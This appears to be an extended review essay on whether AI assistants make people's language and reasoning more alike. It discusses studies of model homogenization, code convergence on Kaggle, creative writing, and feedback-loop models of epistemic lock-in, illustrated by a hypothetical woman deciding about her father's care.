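Programming is a closer parallel. According to Wu and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin found that AI assistance can weaken people's ability to read code and find errors in it, which programmers need in order to check what an AI has written. That study was also small. None of this work shows that relying on an assistant makes people less able to recognise the faults of its method or to switch to another, which lock-in would require.

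Faults in a method are harder to notice than faults in an answer. Anyone who suspects that the bulb doesn't cost €2 can add up the prices, but Marta needs some experience of keeping inconvenient promises to see that a list of pros and cons is the wrong way to treat one. Researchers could test for the loss by randomly assigning people to an assistant that decides for them, one that only asks questions, or none. After some months, they would give everyone advice that contained no factual errors but used an unsuitable method, record who objected, and then ask everyone to reach a decision in some other way. If the first group objected less often and struggled more with the alternative, the second step would have much better support.

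The two risks may also affect different people. Someone who asks for explanations and argues with them keeps practising her own reasoning, but she is also the most exposed to how the assistant reasons. People who ask only for answers pick up little of its style but lose more practice. The assistant's style of reasoning could therefore spread through its most engaged users while the others lose the ability to challenge it.

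## Whether people who use the same AI come to think alike

One way of reasoning could become dominant only if Marta and her neighbours picked up the same habits from their assistants. This depends on how similar the assistants are and how much of that similarity carries over into what people write and decide. Models give very similar answers to simple questions. The evidence about their users is more mixed, because people's work can look alike on the surface while their ideas stay varied.

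### How training can narrow a model

A model that only imitated its training text could produce quite varied output. If 30 percent of writers named the oak when they needed a tree, a perfect imitator would name it 30 percent of the time. But the text that developers collect overrepresents some groups, particularly English speakers in rich countries, and models learn common patterns more easily than rare ones. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) calls the result "mode collapse": a model's output concentrates on the most common patterns and loses many of the others.

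Preference tuning can narrow the output further. Suppose six raters in ten prefer a list of pros and cons, and four prefer a story about someone who faced the same decision. A model that matched the raters' preferences would write the list 60 percent of the time. But the training rewards the answer that more raters prefer, so the model scores best if it always writes the list. Developers usually limit how far this training can move a model from its earlier behaviour, which reduces this narrowing.

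In mathematics and programming, developers also reward models for final answers that software can check. Finding a second way to the same answer brings no extra reward, so the most reliable method tends to crowd out the others. Methods whose results software can't check, such as asking a cousin who once faced the same choice, bring no reward at all. The favoured method isn't always the best. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* describes a test in which a model had to learn vehicle labels, most of which followed a simple rule. The model took four times as long to learn them when it reasoned step by step, because it kept applying the rule to the exceptions.

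### The "Artificial Hivemind"

The best-known evidence that models resemble each other comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues. They asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and reported that the answers fell into two main groups, one calling time a river and the other a weaver. They found similar repetition in answers to many other open-ended requests, both within each model and between models.

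To measure convergence, Jiang and colleagues used a program that turns each answer into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have nothing in common. They counted two answers as convergent if their similarity was above 0.8. Even with a sampling method meant to add variety, 61 percent of pairs of answers to the same request were above that threshold.

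Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), partly using answers that the original team had shared. Of those answers, 90 percent described time as a river and only 3 percent linked it to weaving. So the answers had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, rather than falling into two groups. Time was also one of the topics with the least varied answers, out of the twelve that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

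Their more important objection is that the original study compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which have a typical similarity of about 0.11. Any two sensible answers to one request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. When Schaeffer and colleagues looked only at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 percent of the pairs passed the 0.8 threshold. A metaphor about a river and one about a thief could therefore count as convergence. Some of the effect remains after this correction, because pairs in the original study passed the threshold two to three times as often as these pairs did.

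The original study also didn't compare the models' answers with people's. People have called time a river since Heraclitus, so a model that keeps doing it may just be imitating them well. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but abandoned them because they suspected AI had written most of them.

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) avoids the difficulty of comparing meanings by asking for single words. He gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree", eight times each, and counted identical answers. "Oak" made up 95 percent of the trees the models named. In an older survey of American students, 31 percent named oak first. Across the 20 categories with comparable human data, the most common answer made up an average of 69 percent of the models' replies and 36 percent of the students' first responses.

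This isn't a matched experiment, because the students listed as many examples as they could while the models gave one word. The students were also a narrow group, though a broader one would probably have looked even more varied. The models were more varied than the students when naming a country. Sixty-six percent of the students named their own, which the models almost never named. This suggests that some human variety comes from living in a particular place, which a model doesn't do.

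When models don't give the most common answer, they often give the same alternative. Of the condiments they named other than ketchup, 91 percent were mustard. A person who consults a second assistant may therefore get a much less independent opinion than she expects. But naming a tree takes no reasoning, and models that all answer "oak" could still give different answers to questions about care homes.

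### Where the similarity comes from

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found that most of the similarity was present before preference tuning. They studied two families of models whose developers had published versions from several stages of training. After the initial training on text, developers usually train a model to imitate examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. Answers to the same request were already very similar after this stage. Preference tuning and training for correct answers made them only slightly more similar, so changing preference tuning alone may not make answers much more varied.

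To test whether the examples had taught the model which ideas to favour, Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned a small model themselves. They taught it to write metaphors without showing it any about time, and it still came to favour comparing time to a river. In other runs they added one metaphor for each of five topics. When the metaphor used an idea the model already favoured, that idea appeared in 48 to 92 percent of later answers on the topic. A metaphor comparing time to a sandwich had no such effect until they repeated it at least five times.

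Fortier and colleagues could even produce the similarity without further training. When they began a request with an assistant's phrase, "Sure! Happy to help", one untuned model compared time to a river in 87 percent of its responses. They conclude that models get the ideas they repeat most from the text they are first trained on, and that fine-tuning mostly brings those ideas out. The fine-tuning experiments used one small model and five topics, so this may not hold for the largest assistants or for anything more complicated than a metaphor. But Parikh also found that models often leaned towards the common answers before supervised fine-tuning, and moved closest to them during it.

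This matters for lock-in because competing companies train on much of the same public text, so Marta might switch to another company's assistant and find the same habits. Still, the similarity isn't fixed. Parikh found that two DeepSeek models with the same initial training differed greatly in how conventional their answers were, and that some of Anthropic's newer models had moved away from the common answers. Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied metaphors by telling models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, though they found no clear increase in the number of different ideas. But a user has to know she wants something different to ask for it, and Marta, who is happy with her lists, has no reason to ask.

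### Analytic and holistic judgement

Models might also share a cultural slant. Psychologists distinguish analytic judgement, which focuses on an object and the category or rule that applies to it, from holistic judgement, which focuses more on context and relationships. If asked which two of a nurse, a teacher and a patient belong together, an analytic thinker might choose the nurse and the teacher, because both are professions, while a holistic thinker might choose the nurse and the patient, because one looks after the other. Marta's lists are analytic in roughly this sense, because they separate each consideration from her family's history and treat it as an item of a general kind.

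Evidence is mixed on whether models lean towards analytic judgement because their training data is mostly English. *The Cultural Psychology of Large Language Models* (2023) gave the dominance of English text as a reason to expect this of ChatGPT before testing it, but added that preference tuning could push the model either way. *Contrasting Cognitive Styles in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that the balance between analytic and holistic descriptions of pictures depends mostly on the language of the answer. Japanese descriptions were more holistic than English ones, while Spanish ones resembled the English. But *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026), which compared American and Chinese models, often found the reverse of the pattern seen in people. For instance, the American image generator produced more holistic pictures than the Chinese one.

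A company's nationality is therefore a poor guide to its model's judgments. If the language of the conversation matters more, the same assistant might encourage different styles of thinking in Japanese and English speakers. A style could then become dominant among speakers of one language without spreading to speakers of others.

The evidence of a slant in opinions is clearer. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani describe tests in which GPT-3.5 answered questionnaires about values 1,000 times. Its answers varied much less than those of people around the world and were closest to those of people in rich Western democracies. But GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a model's Western opinions on subjects such as the family don't show how it weighs evidence.

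### Language, perspective and reasoning

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani argue that models are narrowing people's language, perspectives and reasoning. Their argument is strongest if these changes are connected. Suppose Marta asks for help with a letter to her sister, and the assistant suggests writing that they need to "balance his needs with ours". The phrase is smoother than her own, but it also presents the decision as a matter of balance, which encourages her to list considerations on each side. By accepting the wording, she has also accepted a perspective and the start of a method, which leave little room in the letter for her promise to her father.

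Schools and books have also taught many people to reason alike, but a pupil has to learn a method and apply it herself, and she changes it along the way. An AI assistant supplies finished reasoning, and hundreds of millions of people get it from a few similar models. Even people who never use an assistant may feel the effect. Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike* quotes Sourati, who says he would feel pressure to reason like those around him because it would seem more credible. Once readers expect a balanced list of considerations, a letter that rests on a single promise may look careless, even if its writer never used an assistant.

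A shared style of reasoning could do harm even if it were better than most people's own. Sourati and colleagues cite work suggesting that groups whose members approach problems differently can outperform groups of the most able people, because people who reason alike tend to miss the same things. They accept that variety also has drawbacks, since people who share a language and some standards find it easier to work together.

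The evidence is strongest for language. Besides the podcasts in which "delve" spread and then declined, Sourati and colleagues describe research showing that texts polished by models were more alike in their complexity, and that it was harder to identify the writer's age, gender, politics or personality from them. For effects on people's perspectives, they can point to the experiments with biased writing assistants, although the researchers had told those assistants which side to take.

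Reasoning has the least direct evidence, even though it matters most for epistemic lock-in. In the main experiments that Sourati and colleagues cite on this point, people came up with ideas, and AI made those ideas more similar. This is weak evidence about the methods people used to reach them. Sourati and colleagues call for long-term studies of how people's reasoning strategies change, because none yet exist. The connection between the three is therefore plausible but not established.

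### What programmers leave to the machine

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Gordon Burtch (2026) tried to separate similar wording from similar thinking by studying computer code. The study covers 61,565 programs that people published between 2019 and mid-2026 for competitions on Kaggle, a website where contestants build models to make predictions from data. Everyone in a competition works on the same problem, so differences between programs reflect choices by the contestants or their AI assistants.

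He began with a choice that hardly matters. These programs use random numbers, for example to decide which data to set aside for testing. A programmer can fix a starting number, called a seed, so that the program makes the same random choices each time it runs. Almost any number will do, but programmers have long been fond of 42, the answer to the ultimate question in Douglas Adams's *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about 42 percent of the programs with a seed used this number. By May 2026, 92 percent did. The share had been rising by about 0.3 percentage points a month before the release and rose by about 1.2 a month afterwards. (Burtch's text gives 0.9, but in his regression that is the amount by which the monthly rise increased.)

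Burtch then compared whole programs in two ways, after removing comments and hiding the seeds. One measure looks at the words and symbols in the code and gives more weight to rare ones, so it mainly detects similar wording. The other uses embeddings from a system designed to find code that does similar things, so it mainly detects similar approaches. To check them, he wrote 25 test programs that combined five approaches with five ways of naming variables. These were the average distances between programs, where 0 means that the measure can't tell them apart:

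| Pair of programs | Distance in wording | Distance in approach |
|---|---|---|
| Same approach, different names | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| Different approach, same names | 0.10 | 0.27 |

In the real competitions, wording became more alike after ChatGPT's release. Compared with the earlier trend, the average distance in wording fell by 0.0017 a month, which adds up to about 0.07 by mid-2026, from a starting point of 0.78. Burtch detected no such change in approach. He found the same pattern when he looked only at people who had been competing since before ChatGPT, so the change in wording didn't come just from an influx of beginners who relied on AI.

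Burtch detected no change in approach, but the margin of error around the estimate, a fall of 0.0007 a month, includes a fall as large as the one in wording. Competitions with more signs of AI use also had somewhat more similar approaches, though this association was about half as strong as the one for wording. However, a second embedding system also showed no narrowing of approach. When Burtch examined parts of the code separately, the commands for routine jobs, such as loading data and drawing charts, had converged, but those that call a machine-learning method had not. Together, the results make a large narrowing of approach on Kaggle unlikely, but a modest one remains possible.

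Burtch explains this by which choices people leave to the assistant. A contestant who cares which algorithm she uses will name it in her request, so algorithms stay varied. She probably won't specify variable names or a random seed, so the assistant chooses them, and it makes much the same choices for everyone.

This account is reassuring about Kaggle but rather worrying about Marta. She gives the assistant the subject, and perhaps some of the options, but has never told it how to reason about them, so it chooses the method. Most people probably do the same, since it would seem odd to ask for advice about a care home and add that promises should settle the matter. Someone who knows only one way of deciding can't specify another. If Burtch is right, advice could converge on one method while people continue to disagree about what to do.

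He acknowledges limits to the account. Kaggle ranks its contestants, so each has a reason to try something the others haven't. A programmer doing routine work, who only wants to fix a bug, may leave the whole approach to the assistant. People may also hand over more choices as they come to believe that the assistant knows better. His data also include only programs that contestants chose to publish.

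Even harmless conventions can show that people depend on a common source, and Burtch gives a reason to care about that dependence. Kaggle ranks entries on one set of test data during a competition and on hidden data at the end. In the competitions whose programs were most alike, large collective drops in performance on the hidden data were about twice as common. This is what one would expect if many contestants had made the same mistake, but the similarity may not be the cause, because some problems may produce both similar programs and large drops.

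### Better stories that are more alike

Experiments on writing and brainstorming are less reassuring than the Kaggle evidence, perhaps because their participants ask AI for the actual ideas. The best-known early result comes from Doshi and Hauser (2024). *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI and work, reports that in their study, readers found stories written with AI help more creative and enjoyable, but these stories were also more similar to each other than stories people wrote alone.

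*Epitome* (2025) repeated the experiment in Chinese, randomly assigning writers to receive zero, one or five AI suggestions. Stories by writers who received suggestions were 9 to 11 percent more similar to each other than stories by writers who received none. A single suggestion improved quality, while five reduced variety. With only 31 writers in three groups, the replication is too small to show much about the size of the effect.

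Studies of other tasks point in the same direction. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes an experiment by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski in which people who brainstormed with ChatGPT had more similar ideas than people who worked without it. It also cites Moon, Green and Kushlev, who found that each additional human essay added two to eight times as much variety to a collection as each additional GPT-4 essay. That study compared people with a model, so it shows what might happen if people submitted the model's essays unchanged. The most extreme result reported in *AI and jobs* is that only 6 percent of ChatGPT's ideas for a toy were unique, while all of the human ideas were.

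These experiments include the human comparison that *Artificial Hivemind* lacked. But most of them measure the similarity of whole texts, which makes it hard to tell shared ideas from shared phrasing. Burtch criticizes the research in general for this, and cites a recent experiment in which ChatGPT polished students' solutions without narrowing the range of their ideas. The toy result is harder to explain by phrasing alone, since so few of the ideas were unique.

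*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that as more people in a group adopted the same AI, the quality of each person's work rose but the group's work became less varied. The group's work stayed more varied when people worked with the AI in smaller steps, and when the AIs differed.

To see how everyone can do better while the group loses variety, suppose four care homes want to prevent falls among their residents. Each has an idea of its own with a 40 percent chance of working, and the ideas succeed or fail independently. An assistant offers every home the same better idea, which has a 60 percent chance of working and will work either everywhere or nowhere. If no home takes the advice, the chance that at least one succeeds is

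1 − 0.6⁴ = 87 percent.

If all four take it, they succeed or fail together, and the chance is only 60 percent. The cases in between are also instructive:

| Homes that use the assistant's idea | Different ideas tried | Average chance for each home | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 40% | 87% |
| 1 | 4 | 45% | 91% |
| 2 | 3 | 50% | 86% |
| 3 | 2 | 55% | 76% |
| 4 | 1 | 60% | 60% |

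The first home to take the advice helps the group, because it replaces a weaker idea with a better one that no other home is trying. Each home that follows also raises its own chance of finding a solution from 40 to 60 percent, but makes it less likely that any home will find one. Each manager would still be right to say that the assistant had helped.

The loss matters if the homes share what they learn, because it is then better for them to try different things first and adopt what succeeds. If they never do, residents are best off when all four use the assistant's idea. Similarly, if everyone in a society uses the best available method of reasoning, they will make good decisions for a while, but fewer people could discover a better one.

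### Which questions scientists ask

Science depends on this sort of exploration, and scientists publish what they find, so others can copy it. Hao, Xu and colleagues studied the effect of AI on natural scientists in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), which *Nature* published in 2026. On average, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became team leaders 1.4 years earlier. But the same study found that adopting AI reduced the variety of topics that scientists studied as a group, as *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) notes.

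Hao and colleagues accept that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Ambitious scientists in crowded, fashionable fields may have been the first to adopt AI, and would have published more anyway. The study also covers several generations of technology, from early machine learning to large language models. A biologist who uses software to count cells doesn't converse with it, and so has little opportunity to pick up a style of reasoning from it.

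A tool can still influence which questions people ask, which is part of an epistemic style. Hao and colleagues suggest that future AI should help scientists observe and experiment, as well as analyse existing data. If today's tools work best where there are plenty of data, they will make some questions much easier to answer than others, and scientists who need publications will tend to choose the easier ones. A field could keep all its standards of evidence while hardly anyone worked on questions that nobody had collected data on.

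*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* calls the overall effect on creativity uncertain, because faster progress on familiar problems might make up for less exploration of unfamiliar ones. To find out whether assistants contribute to the narrowing, researchers would have to distinguish scientists who ask a language model what to study from those who use one to analyse data or edit their prose. Hao and colleagues' method can't do this reliably, because it misses AI use that papers don't mention.

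## The feedback loop between models and their users

If using a model changes how people write and rate answers, and developers train the next models on that writing and those ratings, a small bias could grow with each cycle. Qiu and colleagues built a mathematical model of this feedback loop, simulated it with language models, and looked for signs of it in real conversations with ChatGPT. They worry mainly about double counting, where people treat an AI's answer as independent evidence even though the answer partly repeats what they and others have already told the AI.

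### How evidence gets counted twice

In the model, a group tries to estimate one number. Suppose Marta and 99 other people with ageing parents want to know how many weeks residents usually take to settle into a care home. In each round, every person hears about one new resident, and these cases are their private evidence. Any single case is a poor guide, but the average of many would be close to the truth.

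They also consult the same AI. Marta combines her private average with the AI's answer to form an overall belief. She then reports that belief to the AI, but not the private average behind it. The AI combines everyone's reports into its answer for the next round.

Every belief comes with a degree of confidence, which for this example can be counted in residents. (Formally it is precision, the inverse of the variance.) Suppose Marta has heard about four residents, who took 10 weeks on average. The AI's answer is 14 weeks, with the confidence of someone who has heard about 50. She gives this confidence 12 percent of its face value, so the answer counts as six residents, and her overall belief becomes

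(4 × 10 + 6 × 14) / (4 + 6) = 12.4 weeks.

She is now as confident as someone who has heard about ten residents. When she reports her belief, the AI treats it as new evidence about ten residents, though she learned about six of them from the AI.

In general, let pᵢ be the amount of private evidence that participant i has, mᵢ its average, bᵢ her overall belief and qᵢ her confidence in it. The trust weight wᵢⱼ is the share of j's stated confidence that i accepts. In each round,

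new qᵢ = pᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ qⱼ

new bᵢ = (pᵢ mᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ qⱼ bⱼ) / new qᵢ,

where the sums use the other participants' beliefs from the round before. In the simplest version there are N participants, one AI and N − 1 users who never talk to each other. The AI gives each user a weight of λ₁, which represents how strongly its training follows people's preferences, and each user gives the AI a weight of λ₂.

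### When echoes grow

Take 100 users and one AI, and set both weights to 0.08. If each user gains one unit of confidence in the first round, the AI receives 100 × 0.08 = 8 units. Each user then hears the AI's answer and accepts 0.08 × 8 = 0.64 units. So after two rounds, the original evidence has come back as an echo with 64 percent of its weight. If both weights are 0.12, the AI receives 12 units and each user gets back 1.44, more than she put in. The echo continues to shrink or grow at the same rate:

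| Rounds since the first | Echo, trust of 0.08 | Echo, trust of 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 38 |

The boundary between the two cases is

(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂ = 1.

A trip from the users to the AI and back takes two rounds, so each round multiplies the echo by the square root of this product, which is 0.8 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. This loop strength is the spectral radius of the table of trust weights and can be calculated for any network of people and AIs.

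Above the boundary, early evidence dominates because the loop has had the most time to amplify it. With a loop strength of 1.2, evidence from the first ten rounds makes up about 84 percent of each user's belief in the long run, no matter how many rounds follow. Below the boundary, the feedback from each round's evidence fades, so every round ends up with almost the same weight and the group's belief approaches the truth.

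Qiu and colleagues simulated these equations and got the expected pattern. With the product at 0.9, the group's beliefs converged on the truth. At 1.1, the group settled on an incorrect number in all 15 runs and grew more confident in it.

### What the theorem shows

Qiu and colleagues' general theorem should be that when the loop strength is below 1, everyone's overall belief converges on the truth with probability 1, and when it is above 1, at least one participant's overall belief has zero probability of converging on the truth. With one AI and many users, the failure affects everyone, because the AI connects them all. For loop strengths above 1, the printed theorem refers to the private average instead of the overall belief. That can't be right, because the private average is just the mean of a person's own observations, and it converges however much she trusts anyone. The proof in the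 appendix is about the overall belief.

(The theorem also claims that everyone fails whenever the matrix of trust weights can be inverted. This is too strong. Two communities that never communicate can form such a matrix, and one could lock in while the other finds the truth.)

A group with "zero probability of converging on the truth" can still be close to it, since a belief that is wrong by even a minute has not converged. In the example with trust of 0.12, the group ends up about as accurate as if it had pooled eleven rounds of cases, or 1,100 residents, and then stopped looking. Marta would need 1,100 rounds to do as well alone. Users with trust of 0.08 eventually do better, but they need about 150 rounds to overtake the locked-in group.

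The loop does more harm if the truth changes. Suppose the homes improve after round 20 and residents start to settle in 6 weeks instead of 10. Evidence from later rounds will never make up more than about 3 percent of the locked-in belief, so the group's estimate will fall by only about a tenth of a week. Shared errors are also harmful. If everyone's first few cases came from one unusually good home, the group would have much less independent evidence than it seemed to, and its early mistake could be large. In both cases, users have good reasons to change their belief, but the weight of their earlier agreement prevents them.

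### How much depends on the assumptions

Nobody in the model corrects for double counting. If the AI's developers knew how much weight Marta had given its last answer, they could subtract that answer's influence from her report and recover her private evidence. Doing this for everyone would remove the loop, however much people trusted the AI. In practice, nobody knows how much an assistant influenced a particular rating or blog post. Asking people for their opinion before they see the AI's answer would help a little, but they may already have seen its earlier answers.

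Users can also protect themselves if they can tell when advice has failed. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which people could copy an AI that tracked the average of the population. The simulation reproduced Rogers' paradox, an older result that easy copying leaves a population no better off, because copiers depend on others to do the learning. The paradox disappeared when people whose copying had failed could override the AI and learn for themselves. Marta could do this after a recipe failed, but she may never find out whether the care home was a mistake.

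The basic model also keeps trust fixed. Qiu and colleagues prove that lock-in still occurs if trust varies slowly and the loop stays clearly above the boundary. Their proof doesn't cover people who lose trust because they notice an error. In principle people could notice one, since their private averages keep getting closer to the truth while the AI's answer stays the same. But an error as small as the one in the example would take more than a thousand cases to detect. A large error would be obvious much sooner, so small errors should be more likely to persist.

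In the example with users, the AI has no evidence of its own and only combines their reports. If it gathered new cases at a steady rate, its early answers would improve, but the boundary would stay where it was because it depends only on trust. Independent evidence would break the loop if it led developers to give users' opinions less weight. Developers already do this in mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. Qiu and colleagues mention such sources of ability and people's own fact-checking as forces against lock-in, but they leave open how strong these forces are.

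The result also depends heavily on the number of users. With 100 users, lock-in requires trust of just over 0.1 in each direction, which Qiu and colleagues call a relatively weak condition. With 1.2 billion, trust of about 0.00003 would be enough, which would make lock-in almost inevitable. But this assumes that the AI adds up everyone's confidence. If it averaged their reports instead, λ₁ would fall as the number of users rose, and the loop would grow only if people counted the AI's confidence at more than its face value. Qiu and colleagues accept that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group gets larger. Training a language model neither adds nor averages users' confidence, so the boundary can't be used to judge how close real assistants are to lock-in.

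The loop can also operate without a new model, because many assistants search the web before they answer. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article based on its list. An assistant that later finds the article will treat the list as outside evidence. Software that detects AI writing wouldn't prevent this, because a person wrote the article.

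### A hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models in place of people. They gave 100 copies of a small OpenAI model opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. One of the four topics was whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round the agents consulted an "authority", another copy of the same model with access to the group's opinions. The researchers told the agents the authority was an expert and how much to trust it. After up to 200 rounds, opinions on all four topics had moved close to one end of the scale. On one topic, the agents began in two opposing camps and ended almost unanimous.

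The instructions explain much of this result. The researchers told the authority to choose one of the existing opinions, and told the agents to take an unambiguous stance and not to call the issue complex. An authority that passes on one opinion at a time will tend to eliminate the others, and agents that can't be moderate will end up at an extreme. The agents also received no new evidence from the world, so the simulation can't test the equations' main prediction, that strong trust outweighs such evidence. Qiu and colleagues list such evidence as something to add.

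### Signs of the loop in ChatGPT conversations

Evidence about real users comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT's models on a separate website over a year. If the loop exists, users' messages should become less varied, especially after developers release a model trained on newer human data.

To measure variety, the researchers had a language model list the concepts in each conversation. They arranged more than five million concepts in a tree, with specific ones such as "prenatal checkup" at the tips and broad groups nearer the root. They then took random pairs of concepts from users' messages and found the smallest branch that contained both:

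diversity = 1 − log(average of tree size / branch size) / log(tree size).

If the tree has a million concepts and every pair meets in a branch of a thousand concepts, diversity is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. Diversity would be 1 if the concepts had nothing in common and 0 if they were all the same. The main analysis used only the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

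On this measure, the messages people sent to GPT-4 became less diverse over the year, but those sent to GPT-3.5 became more diverse. Both trends were statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but they doubt this explains the difference on moral and political subjects. When they included all concepts, diversity fell for both models.

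Their second test used a regression kink design, which looks for a sudden change in the slope of a trend. Most other influences on what people ask, such as the growth of the site, should change gradually. So if diversity starts to fall faster on the day the site switches to a new model version, the switch is a likely cause. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches in the data. The result for one of them, a GPT-3.5 update in early 2024, was fragile, since three alternative measures showed no clear effect and a fourth suggested the opposite effect.

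Some of these changes could have occurred because different people were using the site. The researchers therefore followed individuals among the most active 1 percent of users and tested whether each person's messages became less diverse after each update. All six measures pointed towards a loss of diversity, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

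Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they aren't yet certain why the drops occurred. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides the human data it has learned from. If it wrote better code, for example, people might have asked it more about code and less about ethics. The analysis also measures which subjects people raised with ChatGPT, not what they believed. The questions a person asks are part of her epistemic style, but she may stop raising religion with a chatbot and still discuss it with friends.

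Qiu and colleagues propose randomized trials, run either by AI companies or by outside researchers using a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers. To test whether people pass habits back to models, researchers could also retrain two copies of a model, one on ratings from people who had used it for months and the other on ratings from similar people who had never used it. If the first copy's habits became stronger than the second's, that would be direct evidence of a loop. Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces shows that people can absorb an algorithm's bias, but no study of assistants in ordinary use has yet followed a habit from a model to its users and back.

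### Drifting towards what learners already assume

In Qiu and colleagues' equations, chance determines the outcome, because the group keeps whatever belief its early evidence happened to suggest. The urn models that economists use to describe how technologies spread share this feature. An older model of repeated learning predicts a very different outcome.

In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (2007), Griffiths and Kalish studied chains in which each person learns from the one before. The first learner sees some examples, guesses the rule behind them and produces new examples for the second learner, who does the same for the third. Each learner has a prior, which reflects how much evidence she needs to adopt a given rule. Griffiths and Kalish proved that if each learner adopts a rule with a probability equal to her confidence in it, the chain converges on the prior,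 whatever examples it began with. This happens because the first examples enter the chain only once, while the prior affects every step.

Suppose people can make a decision by listing considerations or by recalling similar cases. Each learner watches her predecessor make one decision, which indicates the correct method 80 percent of the time. Everyone starts with a 70 percent leaning towards lists. If the first person relies on cases, the next has a 48 percent chance of using lists. That chance rises to 63, 68 and 69 percent for the three learners after her, then settles at 70 percent, the same as the starting leaning. If each learner watched more decisions, the chance would rise more slowly but still settle at 70 percent.

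If learners instead always adopt whichever method seems more likely, the result depends on how much they see as well as on the prior, and a leaning can become a certainty. If the initial leaning toward lists were 85 percent, a single decision based on cases would never persuade anyone, and everyone after the first person would make lists.

People in experiments behave much as the theory predicts. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) describes an experiment in which each person learned how two quantities were related and passed their answers on to the next person. Their answers tended to settle on a rising straight line within four generations, whatever relationship the first person had seen.

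This suggests another reason why the 100 simulated people came to agree. They were all copies of one model, so they may have drifted towards that model's existing assumptions, or prior. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) deliberately uses chains of this kind to identify a model's prior. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could run the loop many times from different starting opinions. The runs should end in different places if early accidents decide the outcome, and in the same place if the prior does.

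Griffiths and Kalish assume that all learners have the same prior, but a loop of people and models contains at least two kinds of learner, so it is unclear whose prior would dominate in Marta's case. Learners in their chains also see only what their predecessors produced, while Marta can see what happens to her father, and evidence from outside the chain can move it away from the prior.

### When unusual knowledge becomes too expensive

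*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) models people who choose between learning by traditional methods and using a cheaper AI, whose answers come mostly from the centre of the range of human knowledge. The Decoder reports Peterson's example of someone who asks what causes inflation and gets the answer "monetary policy". The answer leaves out other causes, though it isn't made up.

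*How AI Might Be Recycling—and Shrinking—Knowledge* describes a model in which people decide whether to do their own research by considering only what they will gain from it, although their findings also become public. The public's picture of the world comes from the 100 most recent findings, so the extremes drop out of it if too few people explore them. In the standard version of the model, making AI answers 20 percent cheaper left public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than without the discount.

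That number depends on the settings chosen for the simulation, so it isn't a forecast. Unlike the equations with fixed trust, the model allows for recovery, because people may seek out unusual knowledge when they think it is worth the effort. But someone who has never come across such knowledge will probably underestimate its value. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues that a variety of models would help. This would help less if competing assistants stay as similar as they are now.

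In the economic model in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, communities lose knowledge because people put in less effort. Someone who works out a problem finds an answer for herself and also adds a little to what her community knows. If an AI gives her a personal recommendation instead, she saves the effort, but the community learns nothing. Marta's questions to other families, for example, might have taught them something too. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), an appraisal of the model, accepts this mechanism but notes that the size of the effect depends on how sharply people cut their effort when AI improves, which the original paper didn't measure. The appraisal also questions the model's assumption that AI can't produce general knowledge of its own.

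### A shared style without a loop

People can become more alike even if models never learn from them. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model writers who each have a preferred style but also move towards the style of an AI. A style here is a set of proportions, such as how often a writer uses each of several phrases. In the long run,

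writer's style = (1 − λ) × her preferred style + λ × the AI's style,

where λ is her conformity. If everyone has a conformity of 0.6, any two writers end up with 40 percent of the difference they would otherwise have had.

Thejaswi and colleagues then let the AI learn from the writers. If all the writers conform equally, this changes the style they move towards but not how far apart they end up. The average of their preferred styles gradually replaces the AI's original style. Retraining would therefore erase any quirks a company had built into its first model, whereas in Qiu and colleagues' equations those quirks would last.

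The two models disagree because Thejaswi and colleagues keep each writer's preferred style fixed. However long a writer uses the AI, this preference keeps pulling her style back towards the way she wrote before. The worry about lock-in is that using the AI would change the preference too.

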